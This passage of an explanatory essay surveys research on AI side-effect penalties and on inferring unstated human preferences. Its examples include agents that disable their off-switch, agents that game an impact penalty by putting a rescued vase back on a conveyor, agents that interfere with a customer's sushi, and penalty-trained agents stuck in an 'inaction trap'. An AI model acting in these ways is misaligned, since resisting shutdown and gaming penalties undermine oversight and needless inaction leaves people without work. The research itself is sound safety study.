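The agent gets 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move, and it can keep moving afterward. The direct route takes two moves and breaks the vase, while the detour along the bottom row takes four. Without a penalty, the direct route is worth 8 and the detour 6, so the agent breaks the vase.

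A state of this world consists of the agent's position and the condition of the vase. There are five states in which the vase is intact, because the agent cannot enter the vase's square without breaking it, and six in which it is broken. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γ^N

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is below 1, states that take longer to reach count as less reachable. If γ is exactly 1, R is simply the probability that the agent can get to y at all.

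Relative reachability, their deviation measure, is the average loss of reachability over all states:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s, and |S| is the number of states. With γ at 1, an agent that has not touched the vase can still reach all eleven states. Once it has broken the vase, it can reach only six, so d is 5/11, or 0.45. The detour leaves all eleven states reachable, so its d is zero. If the penalty applies once, the agent takes the detour whenever β is above 4.4, even though nobody has told it that vases matter.

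Earlier methods measured only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, so they gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a short route, which pushes the box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer one, which pushes it to the right. Even the push to the right can't be undone exactly, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back. Agents with the older measure therefore received the maximum penalty either way, and they pushed the box into the corner. Agents with relative reachability pushed it to the right, because a box in the corner makes more states unreachable.

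The calculation compares every pair of states, which is impossible in anything much larger than a gridworld. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states instead.

### Protecting the ability to pursue other rewards

Turner and colleagues replace states with auxiliary reward functions, which are rewards the agent could have been pursuing instead of its own. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action for changing how well the agent could do at these other tasks. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the agent could collect under auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at i. Let "wait" stand for doing nothing for one step. Then

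Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, wait)|

Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, wait)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the task reward, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Because of the division, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten does not change the AUP reward.

Suppose the vase gridworld has two auxiliary rewards. One gives 1 for every step that begins with the vase intact, and the other gives 1 for every step that begins with the agent on the goal square. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's possible first actions compare as follows.

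| Opening action | Attainable vase reward | Attainable goal-square reward | Penalty / Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 7.29 | 0 |
| Move right and break the vase | 1 | 8.10 | 0.57 |
| Move down | 10 | 6.56 | 0.04 |

Over the whole journey, the penalties total 0.68λ on the direct route and 0.18λ on the detour. The detour takes two extra moves, so the agent prefers it when λ is above about 4 (ignoring any discounting of the task reward).

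More surprisingly, Turner and colleagues found that the designer didn't need to have vases in mind, because auxiliary rewards drawn at random also made their agents cautious. They used thirty by default, but five were enough. The vase gridworld suggests why. If a reward function assigns a random number to each of the eleven states, there is a 5 in 11 chance that the vase is intact in the highest-scoring state. Breaking the vase would then put that state out of reach, which is a loss for an agent patient enough to care mainly about where it ends up. With five such functions, there is a 95% chance that breaking the vase causes this kind of loss under at least one of them.

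Relative reachability is roughly a special case of AUP that uses one auxiliary reward for each state and penalizes only losses. The AUP agent can learn its Q values from experience, so it doesn't have to compare every pair of states.

Too much caution makes the agent useless. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary reward. After scaling, the penalty for finishing was therefore λ, the weight given to the penalty, and the net reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

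### What to compare the world with

An obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but an agent that uses it may interfere with changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once he has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists. Agents that compared the world with its starting state took the dish off the belt before he could eat, although this did not help them reach their goal.

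The inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the world with how it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats his sushi in both cases, so the agent receives no penalty. But it creates another bad incentive, called offsetting. In a second gridworld, a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break unless the agent lifts it off, which earns the agent a reward. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an agent that saves it is penalized for the difference at every step. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Agents did this unless they were penalized only for irreversible losses. Lifting the vase off the belt is reversible, so those agents had no penalty to offset.

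The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be if the agent had skipped only its most recent action. The agent is then penalized at most once for saving the vase, because from the next step on, the baseline also includes the saved vase.

The agent's comparison can miss effects that take time to appear. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the vase is still whole when the agent first compares. By the time it breaks, the vase is on the belt in the baseline too, so the comparison shows no difference. Both groups of researchers therefore simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting with its action and one starting with waiting. Turner and colleagues compare these futures at a single later step, while Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving distant ones less weight.

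Turner and colleagues tested the choices in five gridworlds. In these, the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
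| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, all changes | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

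AUP penalises increases in what an agent can attain, as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can't pursue any auxiliary reward, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can attain. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every change also makes it harder for the agent to bring about good ones.

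Later papers have taken different approaches. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes. By Turner and colleagues' argument, this would not stop an agent from avoiding shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), on agents that accept correction, includes an AUP penalty among several utilities and proves that the best agent always begins with an action of minimum impact.

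Each baseline rests on a different assumption about why the status quo deserves protection. As Turner and colleagues explain, the starting-state baseline assumes that the world is already arranged to suit people's true objective. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange it that way. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging it in response to what the agent does.

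"Doing nothing" can be a poor default. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road. If it stopped steering at any point, the car would crash and spill any coffee in it. The agent is therefore not penalized for spilling the coffee while it drives safely. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but defaults like this are hard to define for tasks in general.

### Asking which features may change

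Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use a stricter rule. Their agent sorts features into those it knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it has no information about. It does not change the unknown features unless the user gives permission. Since a user would soon tire of questions about every object in the house, the agent has to choose its questions well.

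In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the other side of a room. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require opening a door and either moving box 1, moving box 2, or walking all the way round the boxes. The room also contains a third box and a third door, but the robot doesn't need to ask about them, because its best route would not involve either one, whatever it was told about the other features.

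To choose among the remaining questions, the agent calculates its maximum regret for each. Let q be the features it asks about and c the features that the user would in fact allow it to change. Then u(q, c) is the value of the best plan that changes only features in both q and c, besides those the agent already knows are free. The maximum regret of a question is

MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

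where q′ is any other question of the same size. This is the most the agent could lose by asking q instead of something else. It asks the question for which this figure is lowest.

Suppose the robot already has permission to open the door and can ask about one more feature. For illustration, let the carpet route be worth 10, the box 1 route 8, the box 2 route 7 and the long way round 4.

| Question | Worst case for that question | Best result from another question | Result from this question | Maximum regret |
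|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I dirty the carpet? | only box 1 may move | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| May I move box 1? | only the carpet may change | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| May I move box 2? | only the carpet may change | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The robot asks the user about the carpet. It doesn't need to estimate how likely the user is to say yes, and if the answer is no, it can still take the longer route.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials in a six-by-six grid with ten carpets at random positions. Their algorithm always found a question with the lowest maximum regret, as an exhaustive search would, but in less time. A simpler method that added features to the question one by one did nearly as well when the agent could ask about very few features or almost all of them. The gap was widest when the agent could ask about four of ten relevant features.

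If every route to the switch changes some unknown feature, the agent has no plan that it knows is safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, covers this case. The agent tries to ask as few questions as possible before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

The feed example shows a weakness in yes-or-no permission. If the designer of the feed that was stuck at 17.56 lets the agent change diversity, the agent has no reason to keep any. It lowers diversity to zero, raises revenue and quality to 5.20 each, and leaves the designer with 17.17, less than she had before. She would also have had to limit how much diversity could change. Zhang and colleagues briefly consider limited permissions, such as allowing a box to move only a short distance or a door to be open as long as the agent closes it again, but these increase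 the number of plans the agent has to compare.

### Features missing from the description

All of these methods can protect a feature missing from the utility function only if the agent's model of the world includes it. If the description of the vase gridworld recorded the agent's position but left out the vase, there would be six states. All six would still be reachable after the vase broke, so the penalty would be zero.

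The penalty also depends on how the description divides the world into states. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so the agent would get the same penalty of 5/11 for crushing a paper cup as for breaking an antique vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight learned from human feedback. Turner and colleagues suggest taking auxiliary rewards from tasks the agent has already learned, such as handling vases, cleaning and making widgets, so that the penalty covers anything that affects those tasks. Both proposals would make the penalty more sensible, but they do so by adding information about what people care about.

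Descriptions also matter because two agents can both preserve the status quo and still act differently, depending on which feature they keep constant. In the raincoat example, a woman is dry and has no coat on when it starts to rain. An agent that keeps "coat on" constant leaves her to get wet, while one that keeps "dry" constant brings her the coat.

### Agents that use tools

The gridworld experiments are now several years old, and nobody can list all the states of a company's email and booking systems. In slides that the Future of Life Institute published in 2019, Krakovna herself asked how these methods could scale up, and whether measuring side effects was useful at all if agents could learn to avoid them from human feedback. Recent work on language-model agents mostly still considers reversibility, but for one action at a time.

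*POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls, which are an agent's requests to outside software, by how far later calls could undo them. A call with an exact inverse receives the full weight w. If another call can only compensate for it, the score is w × (1 − loss), so a booking that the agent can cancel for a fee might score 0.8w. A call that permanently uses something up or has effects outside the system scores zero. The scores come from annotations of what each tool does, so somebody has to know which calls reverse which.

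The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) learns from trials that take different actions from the same saved state, an approach similar to the stepwise baseline. Its estimates include the probability that an irreversible action will go through without the required authorisation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the AUP penalty to language-model agents and adjusts its weight as the agent works.

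Developers can also state the rule in words. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a specification that instructs a language model to prefer cautious actions when the consequences may be irreversible, even if the expected outcome is worse. Its justification is that a model can usually return to a missed opportunity but cannot undo a catastrophe.

Language model agents can still be too cautious to be useful. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained only on outcomes completed their tasks but broke many rules, while agents trained only on penalties fell into an "inaction trap" and completed nothing in any run. Combining the two, with some further adjustments, produced agents that usually succeeded and rarely broke a rule. Agents also don't learn to ask questions simply because they are uncertain. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), some test tasks didn't make clear which contact the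 user meant, and none of the trained versions of the model learned to ask.

### A bad or worsening status quo

Keeping unstated features as they are means that any already in a bad state stay that way. Suppose the feed starts with revenue and quality at 6 but diversity and well-being at 2, after years of chasing clicks. U is 16, as in the original example. An agent that holds the two neglected features at 2 raises U to 17.56, which is well short of the possible 20 but still better than the 14.14 that an indifferent agent would reach by lowering them to zero. A designer who notices the problem can also state the neglected features, so that the agent can improve them.

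Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turn this reply into a procedure. In each round, the designer states only the two features that currently give her the most and the least extra utility per unit of budget, and the agent holds everything else constant. Under their assumptions about diminishing returns, this leads to the best possible outcome (their Proposition 5). The feed that was stuck at 17.56 needs two rounds. The designer first states revenue and diversity, which the agent moves from 2 and 6.78 to 5 each, raising U to 18.78. She then states quality and well-being, which also move to 5 each, and U reaches 20. But by the end she has to state all four features, including community well-being, which she originally left out because it was hard to measure.

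Deterioration is harder to deal with. Under either inaction baseline, the agent can let well-being keep falling if it didn't cause the decline, because well-being would have fallen anyway. The starting-state baseline would give the agent a reason to stop the decline, but also a reason to take the customer's sushi. The sushi and the vase both travel along a belt and are gone for good soon after they reach the end. To let the sushi go but rescue the vase, an agent must know that people want to eat sushi and keep their vases whole, and no choice of baseline can provide that information.

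## The view that a partial utility is evidence about the full one

The partial utility itself is one source from which an agent can learn what people want, such as eating sushi and keeping their vases whole. The designer chose its features and weights for a reason, so the agent can treat them as evidence about her true utility instead of a definition of it. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each utility function she might have. For each one, it works out how likely she would have been to write this partial utility, then updates the probabilities to get a posterior.

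A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to reward functions.

### Reading a reward in the light of its tests

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt tracks, so her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. Rob then comes to lava, which Alice never considered and her reward doesn't penalise. If Rob takes the reward literally, it may drive into the lava.

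Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer writes her reward with some test environment in mind, and that she is likely to choose one that makes the agent behave well there. If w is the list of weights in her true utility, then

P(stated reward | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The vector φ lists how much of each feature the agent meets, on average, when it optimises the stated reward in the test environment. w·φ is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by its true weight, so it measures how well the stated reward serves Alice in her tests. The parameter β represents her skill at choosing rewards. If β is zero, she chooses at random, so her choice gives no information about the true weights.

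Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. Dividing by Z(w) means that a candidate utility becomes more probable only if Alice's reward serves it better than the other rewards would have.

In a made-up case, the test environment offers Rob a path of six dirt squares or a short cut of four squares, three of which are grass. Each square Rob crosses lowers Alice's utility by 1. She may also dislike grass, which would lower it by a further 2 per grass square, and she may dislike lava. Rob starts with all four combinations of these possible dislikes equally likely and β at 1. Alice could have written a reward that sends Rob along the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she wrote the first.

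| What Alice might want | Prior | Chance that she writes the dirt reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes grass and lava | 25% | 98% | 44.6% |
| Dislikes grass, doesn't mind lava | 25% | 98% | 44.6% |
| Doesn't mind grass, dislikes lava | 25% | 12% | 5.4% |
| Minds neither | 25% | 12% | 5.4% |

If Alice dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth −6 to her and the short cut −10, so she would almost certainly write the dirt reward. If she doesn't mind grass, the short cut is worth −4 and she would probably write the other reward. Seeing the dirt reward therefore raises Rob's confidence that she dislikes grass from 50% to 89%.

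The agent's confidence that Alice dislikes lava stays at 50%. Neither route contains lava, so the formula multiplies the lava weight by zero for every reward she could have written. The same happens with any feature the test environment lacked. The agent's posterior over that feature's weight is as wide as its prior, and the agent does not treat the missing penalty as evidence that Alice is indifferent.

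Features that always occurred together in the tests cause a similar uncertainty. In another of the paper's gridworlds, two sensors give matching readings on every square of the training map, but on lava one gives the reading for grass and the other gives the reading for the target. Alice's reward relies on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have worked equally well in her tests. A cautious Rob heads for a square that both sensors register as a target.

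More test environments narrow the posterior. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the agent treats them as independent evidence about one true utility. If Alice also wrote a reward for a map with lava, that would resolve the uncertainty about lava that her first reward left. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the set of possible true utilities can differ from the set of rewards a designer can write, so an agent can consider preferences she had no way to state.

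### How much the prior decides

Rob still has to choose a route, and the usual rule is to maximise expected utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this rule ignores most of the agent's uncertainty. When utility is a weighted sum, averaging over many possible utilities gives the same plan as using a single utility with the average weights. If Rob thinks lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average weight is zero, and Rob drives into it just as it would have without any inference.

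In the feed example, suppose diversity and well-being hardly changed while the designer was testing her list. The list then provides no evidence about them, so their average weights come entirely from the prior. With zero floors, an agent that gives revenue and quality a weight of 1 finishes as follows.

| Average weight on C and D | A and B at the end (each) | C and D at the end (each) | True utility, U |
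|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 |
| 0.1 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.48 |
| 0.5 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 18.97 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 18.97 |

If an agent thinks diversity and well-being are equally likely to be worth nothing or to be worth as much as revenue, it gives them an average weight of 0.5 and raises U from 16 to 18.97. If it gives the second possibility only a 10% chance, U falls to 15.48, and the designer would have done better to leave the feed alone. The break-even average weight is one-seventh. Uncertainty therefore protects an unstated feature only if the prior gives that feature a reasonable weight.

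The agent that held diversity and well-being at their starting values reached 19.48. An averaging agent beats that only if its average weight is between about 0.62 and 1.60.

A small weight on the omitted features gives more protection when those features can fall a long way. In the earlier version with deep floors, each unit of well-being lost below zero frees one unit of budget. When revenue is at 7.07, a unit of budget adds only about 0.07 units of revenue, and it adds less as revenue grows. An agent with a weight of 0.1 therefore rejects the trade and leaves U at 15.48 however low the floors are. With a weight of 0.04 and floors at −50, it takes both omitted features to the floor and leaves U at −80, exactly as an agent with no uncertainty would. A designer who fears disaster can get a lot of protection from a rough prior, as long as the weight isn't too close to zero.

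### Planning for the worst candidate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled utilities from the posterior instead of averaging over it, and had Rob choose the plan with the best worst-case score across the sample. Some of the sampled utilities penalise lava heavily, so Rob goes round it. On test maps with 5% lava, agents that planned this way entered the lava less often than agents that took the reward literally.

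The method does not use the probability of each sampled utility. Some researchers go further and use a set of utilities with no probabilities.

Planning for the worst also requires a zero point, which averaging does not. Suppose the feed agent considers only the two utilities above, in which diversity and well-being are worth either nothing or as much as revenue. If it measures value from an empty feed, these features can only add to an outcome's score, so the worst case is always that they are worth nothing. The agent then maximises A + B, and U is 14.14. If it measures gains and losses from the starting feed, losing diversity lowers an outcome's score under the second utility, so the agent chooses 5 for all four features and U is 20. The averaging agent gets 18.97 with either zero point.

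Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this sensitivity to the zero point and compared several choices. Measuring from the robot's typical behaviour in the training map worked best, but they think this was because their training and test maps were similar, and they expect the right choice to vary.

With a wider range of candidates, the worst-case agent stops making trades. If the feed agent also considers that diversity and well-being might be worth three times as much as revenue, it holds both at 6 and finishes at 19.48, just like the agent that leaves unstated features as they are. Worst-case planning also shares that rule's drawbacks. Rob would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots to need to ask their designers follow-up questions.

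### What an intact vase suggests

Designers also leave evidence of what they want outside the partial utility function they write. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) draws this evidence from the state of the environment. If people have been walking through a room for a while and a fragile vase in the middle is still whole, they have probably been avoiding it, which suggests they want it intact.

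An agent can work this out by imagining the past. For each candidate utility, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have led to the present:

P(present state | w) = Σ P(history | w)

The sum covers every history that ends in the present state. Suppose someone who does not care about the vase has an even chance of knocking it over each time she crosses the room, and someone who does care never touches it. After five crossings, the vase survives an indifferent person with probability 1/32. An agent that began with even odds would now be 97% sure that she cares. (These numbers are only for illustration. The paper uses a model in which people usually, but not always, take the better action.)

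Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the stated one and compared the result with three alternatives in small gridworlds.

| Gridworld | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change in features | Relative reachability | Inference from the present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Apples to harvest | fails | fails | fails | passes |
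| Train needs a battery, stated | passes | sometimes | sometimes | passes |
| Train needs a battery, unstated | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Vase far from the person's path | fails | passes | passes | fails |

A penalty on change can have strange results. In the toy train example, the agent with this penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The agent that inferred preferences from the present state gave no weight to the train's location, since no preference about it helped to explain that state.

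In the battery gridworlds, the train stops after ten steps unless someone puts in a fresh battery. The agent sees that one of the two batteries is gone and the train is still running, so it infers that the person wanted the train to run. It therefore uses the last battery, even in the harder version, where its instructions mention only reaching a door. Under relative reachability, the used battery counts as a loss. In the orchard, the agent has no stated reward, but it sees apples in a basket and starts picking more. Shah and colleagues are not sure that people would want this, since a robot might perform a task it had inferred instead of the one it was given.

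The method fails on the last gridworld because the person had no reason to go near the vase. A careless person would also have left it whole, so its survival is not evidence that the person cared about it. The agent did better when it did not know where the person had started, because it then considered routes that passed the vase and treated the vase's survival as evidence.

The agent also has to assume how long people have been acting. If it overestimates this, an intact vase looks like even stronger evidence of care, but two apples in a basket look like evidence that nobody wanted apples much. The inference also would not reveal preferences for good states that people did not bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did not put there.

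Past effort may also have served the wrong aims. The feed that had been optimized for clicks for years had revenue and quality at 6 and the other two features at 2. Those proportions are ideal for someone who cares a third as much about the last two features as about the first two. An agent that infers the designer's preferences from them will give the last two a weight of one-third and finish at 17.89. That is slightly better than the 17.56 it would reach by holding those two features fixed, but the agent has mistaken the old ranking system's objective for the designer's.

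*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the present state as if people had chosen it from all the states that could have come about. The state can then be handled in the same way as more deliberate feedback.

### Completing a goal by watching people

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong combines a partial utility with examples of people pursuing the full one. His series of posts *Goal completion* describes an AI that has to fly a passenger to a space station. Its stated reward is −1 for each turn, so it should hurry. It can change its speed by up to 3 units a turn, but the reward doesn't include the fact that a change of 3 kills the passenger or that a change of 2 is uncomfortable. Some dice on the windshield will fall off if the rocket overshoots, but nobody cares whether they fall.

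The AI also has records of good human pilots, who change speed by only 1 unit a turn. In every record the passenger survives and the dice stay on. Armstrong suggests the AI could learn that only one of these matters by comparing the pilots' behavior with what the stated reward recommends. A pilot who cared only about time would use the strongest acceleration, and real pilots don't, so it must have some drawback. A pilot who cared only about time would not overshoot either, so the records contain no evidence that the dice matter and, as one reader put it, only one of the two constraints is binding.

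The second *Goal completion* post uses a version in which the rocket has to cover 36 squares. When speed changes of 2 are allowed, the best trip under the stated reward takes nine turns, but the human pilots accelerate for six turns and brake for six. The faster trip saves three turns by using eight speed changes of 2, so the pilots must consider each one at least as bad as three-eighths of a turn's delay. In Armstrong's model, the true penalty is ten turns. Such behaviour can show that an unstated penalty exists while leaving its size very uncertain. The AI also cannot tell from these records whether a change of 3 is worse than a change of 2, because the pilots never make either.

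The AI also needs a feature for harsh acceleration before it can give acceleration any weight. Without one, it can match the pilots' average results only by leaving to chance whether it rushes to the station or never docks, which is nothing like how the pilots fly. Armstrong suggests that the AI guess the missing feature. It could try features from a short, structured list and keep whichever best explains the difference between its plan and the pilots'. The list has to be short because the simplified model has 50,000 combinations of state and action, and an AI free to treat each one as a feature could explain anything. He also suggests that the AI show its guesses to people, who may not have thought of the issue before.

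### Finding the features a teacher neglected

People who demonstrate a task can neglect features just as easily as people who write lists. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot might infer that she doesn't mind how close the arm gets to the laptop.

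Their model of the teacher shows why the robot can't tell. The probability that she demonstrates a particular movement is

P(movement) ∝ exp(Σ βi × θi × φi)

where φi is the amount of feature i in the movement, θi is how much she cares about it, and βi is how much attention she paid to it while demonstrating. The weight and the attention appear only as a product. If the product is near zero, the robot cannot determine which of the two is small, however many demonstrations of this kind it sees.

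The robot can at least identify which features are in doubt. When a teacher attends to a feature, its value tends to be similar across her demonstrations, so she probably ignored a feature that varies widely. What counts as wide variation differs by feature, so Merker and colleagues simulated teachers who attended to every possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when the teacher attended to it and when she did not. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these two patterns and chooses the set of neglected features that fits best. Before this, a language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task, such as the distance to an apple.

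The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with twelve people and a real robot arm, this improved the learned reward slightly, while demonstrations without guidance made it slightly worse. Much of the difference came from how the data was processed, because the robot gave a feature extra weight only if it had asked about it. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

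### Asking about those features

Having to demonstrate again puts the work back on a person who has already struggled with it. In a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows two movements and asks which is better. It first sorts the features into three groups and adjusts its prior for each:

- For well-taught features, it keeps the weights it learned from the demonstrations.
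- For underspecified features, it discards what it learned and makes the prior flat, so that no weight is more likely than another.
- For features that look irrelevant, it concentrates the prior near zero, more tightly when the language model is more confident.

The robot then asks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Nearly all its remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so it tends to choose pairs of movements that differ in those features. Without the adjustment, it would use its first few questions to correct mistaken beliefs from the demonstrations. Minimax-regret querying also selects questions by their effect on the agent's plans, but it does not use probabilities.

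Merker and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm in two scenes. In one, the arm carries a utensil past a stove and a person, and in the other, coffee past a laptop and a person. Each scene has four features that matter and four that don't. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the features that mattered, which made twenty cases. After each question, the researchers took the 20 test movements the robot rated highest and scored them by the teacher's true reward.

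Averaged over all cases, the adjusted prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, in the stove scene when the teacher had ignored both the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed. However, when the robot wrongly decided that a well-taught feature was underspecified, it discarded good evidence and was at a disadvantage until the answers made up for the loss.

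In half the conditions of a user study, the robot also told people what it was unsure about, for example "distance to the laptop", and asked them to focus on that. Twelve people each answered ten questions on each of two tasks in every condition. The adjusted prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it most. People found the questions easier with the explanation, though they did not significantly prefer having it. One participant said they were unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

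The simulations showed the difficulty that participant had identified. Answers that depended only on the named feature were very informative at first, but they gave no information about how to trade that feature against the others. An agent needs that information to decide how much of the named feature to give up. When the teacher had ignored only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined.

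The feed example shows how much a question about trade-offs can help. Suppose the agent thinks diversity and well-being have the same weight, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the average is 0.5. It asks the designer to compare a feed with revenue and quality at 7 and the others at 1 with a feed that has all four at 5. She prefers the second, so the weight must be above 0.5. The average rises to 0.75, and the final U rises from 18.97 to 19.80. Another question that halves the range again raises U to 19.96. This requires the designer to be able to judge what community well-being is worth when she sees the two feeds side by side.

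### Features that are not on the candidate list

An agent that had never considered well-being would not have asked any of these questions. If its candidate utilities include only revenue, quality and diversity, it can learn the exact weight of diversity and still finish at 17.32 with well-being at zero. More evidence does not help, because Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a utility whose prior probability is zero.

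Experiments seldom test how a person or a robot would discover a feature that neither already knows about. Merker and colleagues gave their robots a list of candidate features that included everything that mattered, and in the user study of questions they also supplied the correct grouping. They told participants the four objectives beforehand. The results therefore show only that people can help a robot with features both already know about.

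In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' harder gridworlds, Rob has no indicator for lava, only 50 sensor readings that follow a different pattern for each terrain. Alice's reward is a function of those readings. Many other functions would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt but would penalise lava's readings. Rob is therefore uncertain about lava despite having no concept of it, and mostly avoids it.

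This worked less well when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it "target". An agent can be cautious about something nobody named only if the data it receives still reflect the difference after any earlier processing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the right function must be among the candidates. If Rob saw terrain as mixtures of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what Alice wants.

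### Mistaking errors for preferences

All these methods infer what a person wanted from what she did, so they depend on a model of how she acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer's errors are random, and that she is less likely to make an error the worse its results would be in her tests. But if Alice's reward sent Rob over the grass during testing and she failed to notice, Rob would become 98% sure, using the earlier numbers, that she doesn't mind grass.

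This is a more serious problem than the missing lava, because the agent becomes confident rather than uncertain. The feed's designer is especially likely to cause it. If well-being declines slowly over months of testing and she doesn't measure it, she will approve the list, and the agent will take her approval as evidence that she accepts the decline.

Inferring values from people's behavior has similar risks. A reader of Armstrong's first post imagined pilots who spend ten turns on a paper checklist before they take off. An AI that treats everything they do as a sign of what they value might sit still for ten turns too. A later *Goal completion* post tries to separate such cases by distinguishing errors, in which a person selects the wrong action, from biases, in which she follows the wrong plan, and prejudices, which are preferences she would disown if she became aware of them.

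Researchers can include particular kinds of human mistake in their model of a person. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from her movements in a gridworld. But allowing for more kinds of mistake also allows more explanations of the same actions, and a few actions are often not enough to identify one set of preferences.

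Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more observation won't always fix this. Someone who always walks round a vase might want it whole and be good at getting what she wants, or she might equally want it broken and be hopeless at breaking things. Both descriptions predict every step she takes. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that a reasonable preference for simple explanations does not reliably pick out the true one from others that would lead the agent to do great harm. People also have to supply assumptions about which behaviour reflects what a person values, because the agent cannot learn them from observation alone.

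## The view that gaps should remain gaps

An agent that infers a designer's true utility function assumes she has one that ranks any two outcomes, but she may not. If the student looking for a tutor has never decided how to trade off a better grade against a free Tuesday, more evidence about her cannot reveal a ranking, and an agent that ranks the tutors anyway is inventing a preference for her.

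Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, writes that when a person compares two outcomes and will not pick either, AI systems treat her refusal as a sign that she doesn't know the answer or that the outcomes are about equally good. Eckersley thinks she is sometimes torn between objectives she cannot trade off against each other, and that the system should be able to record this.

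### A tie or a gap

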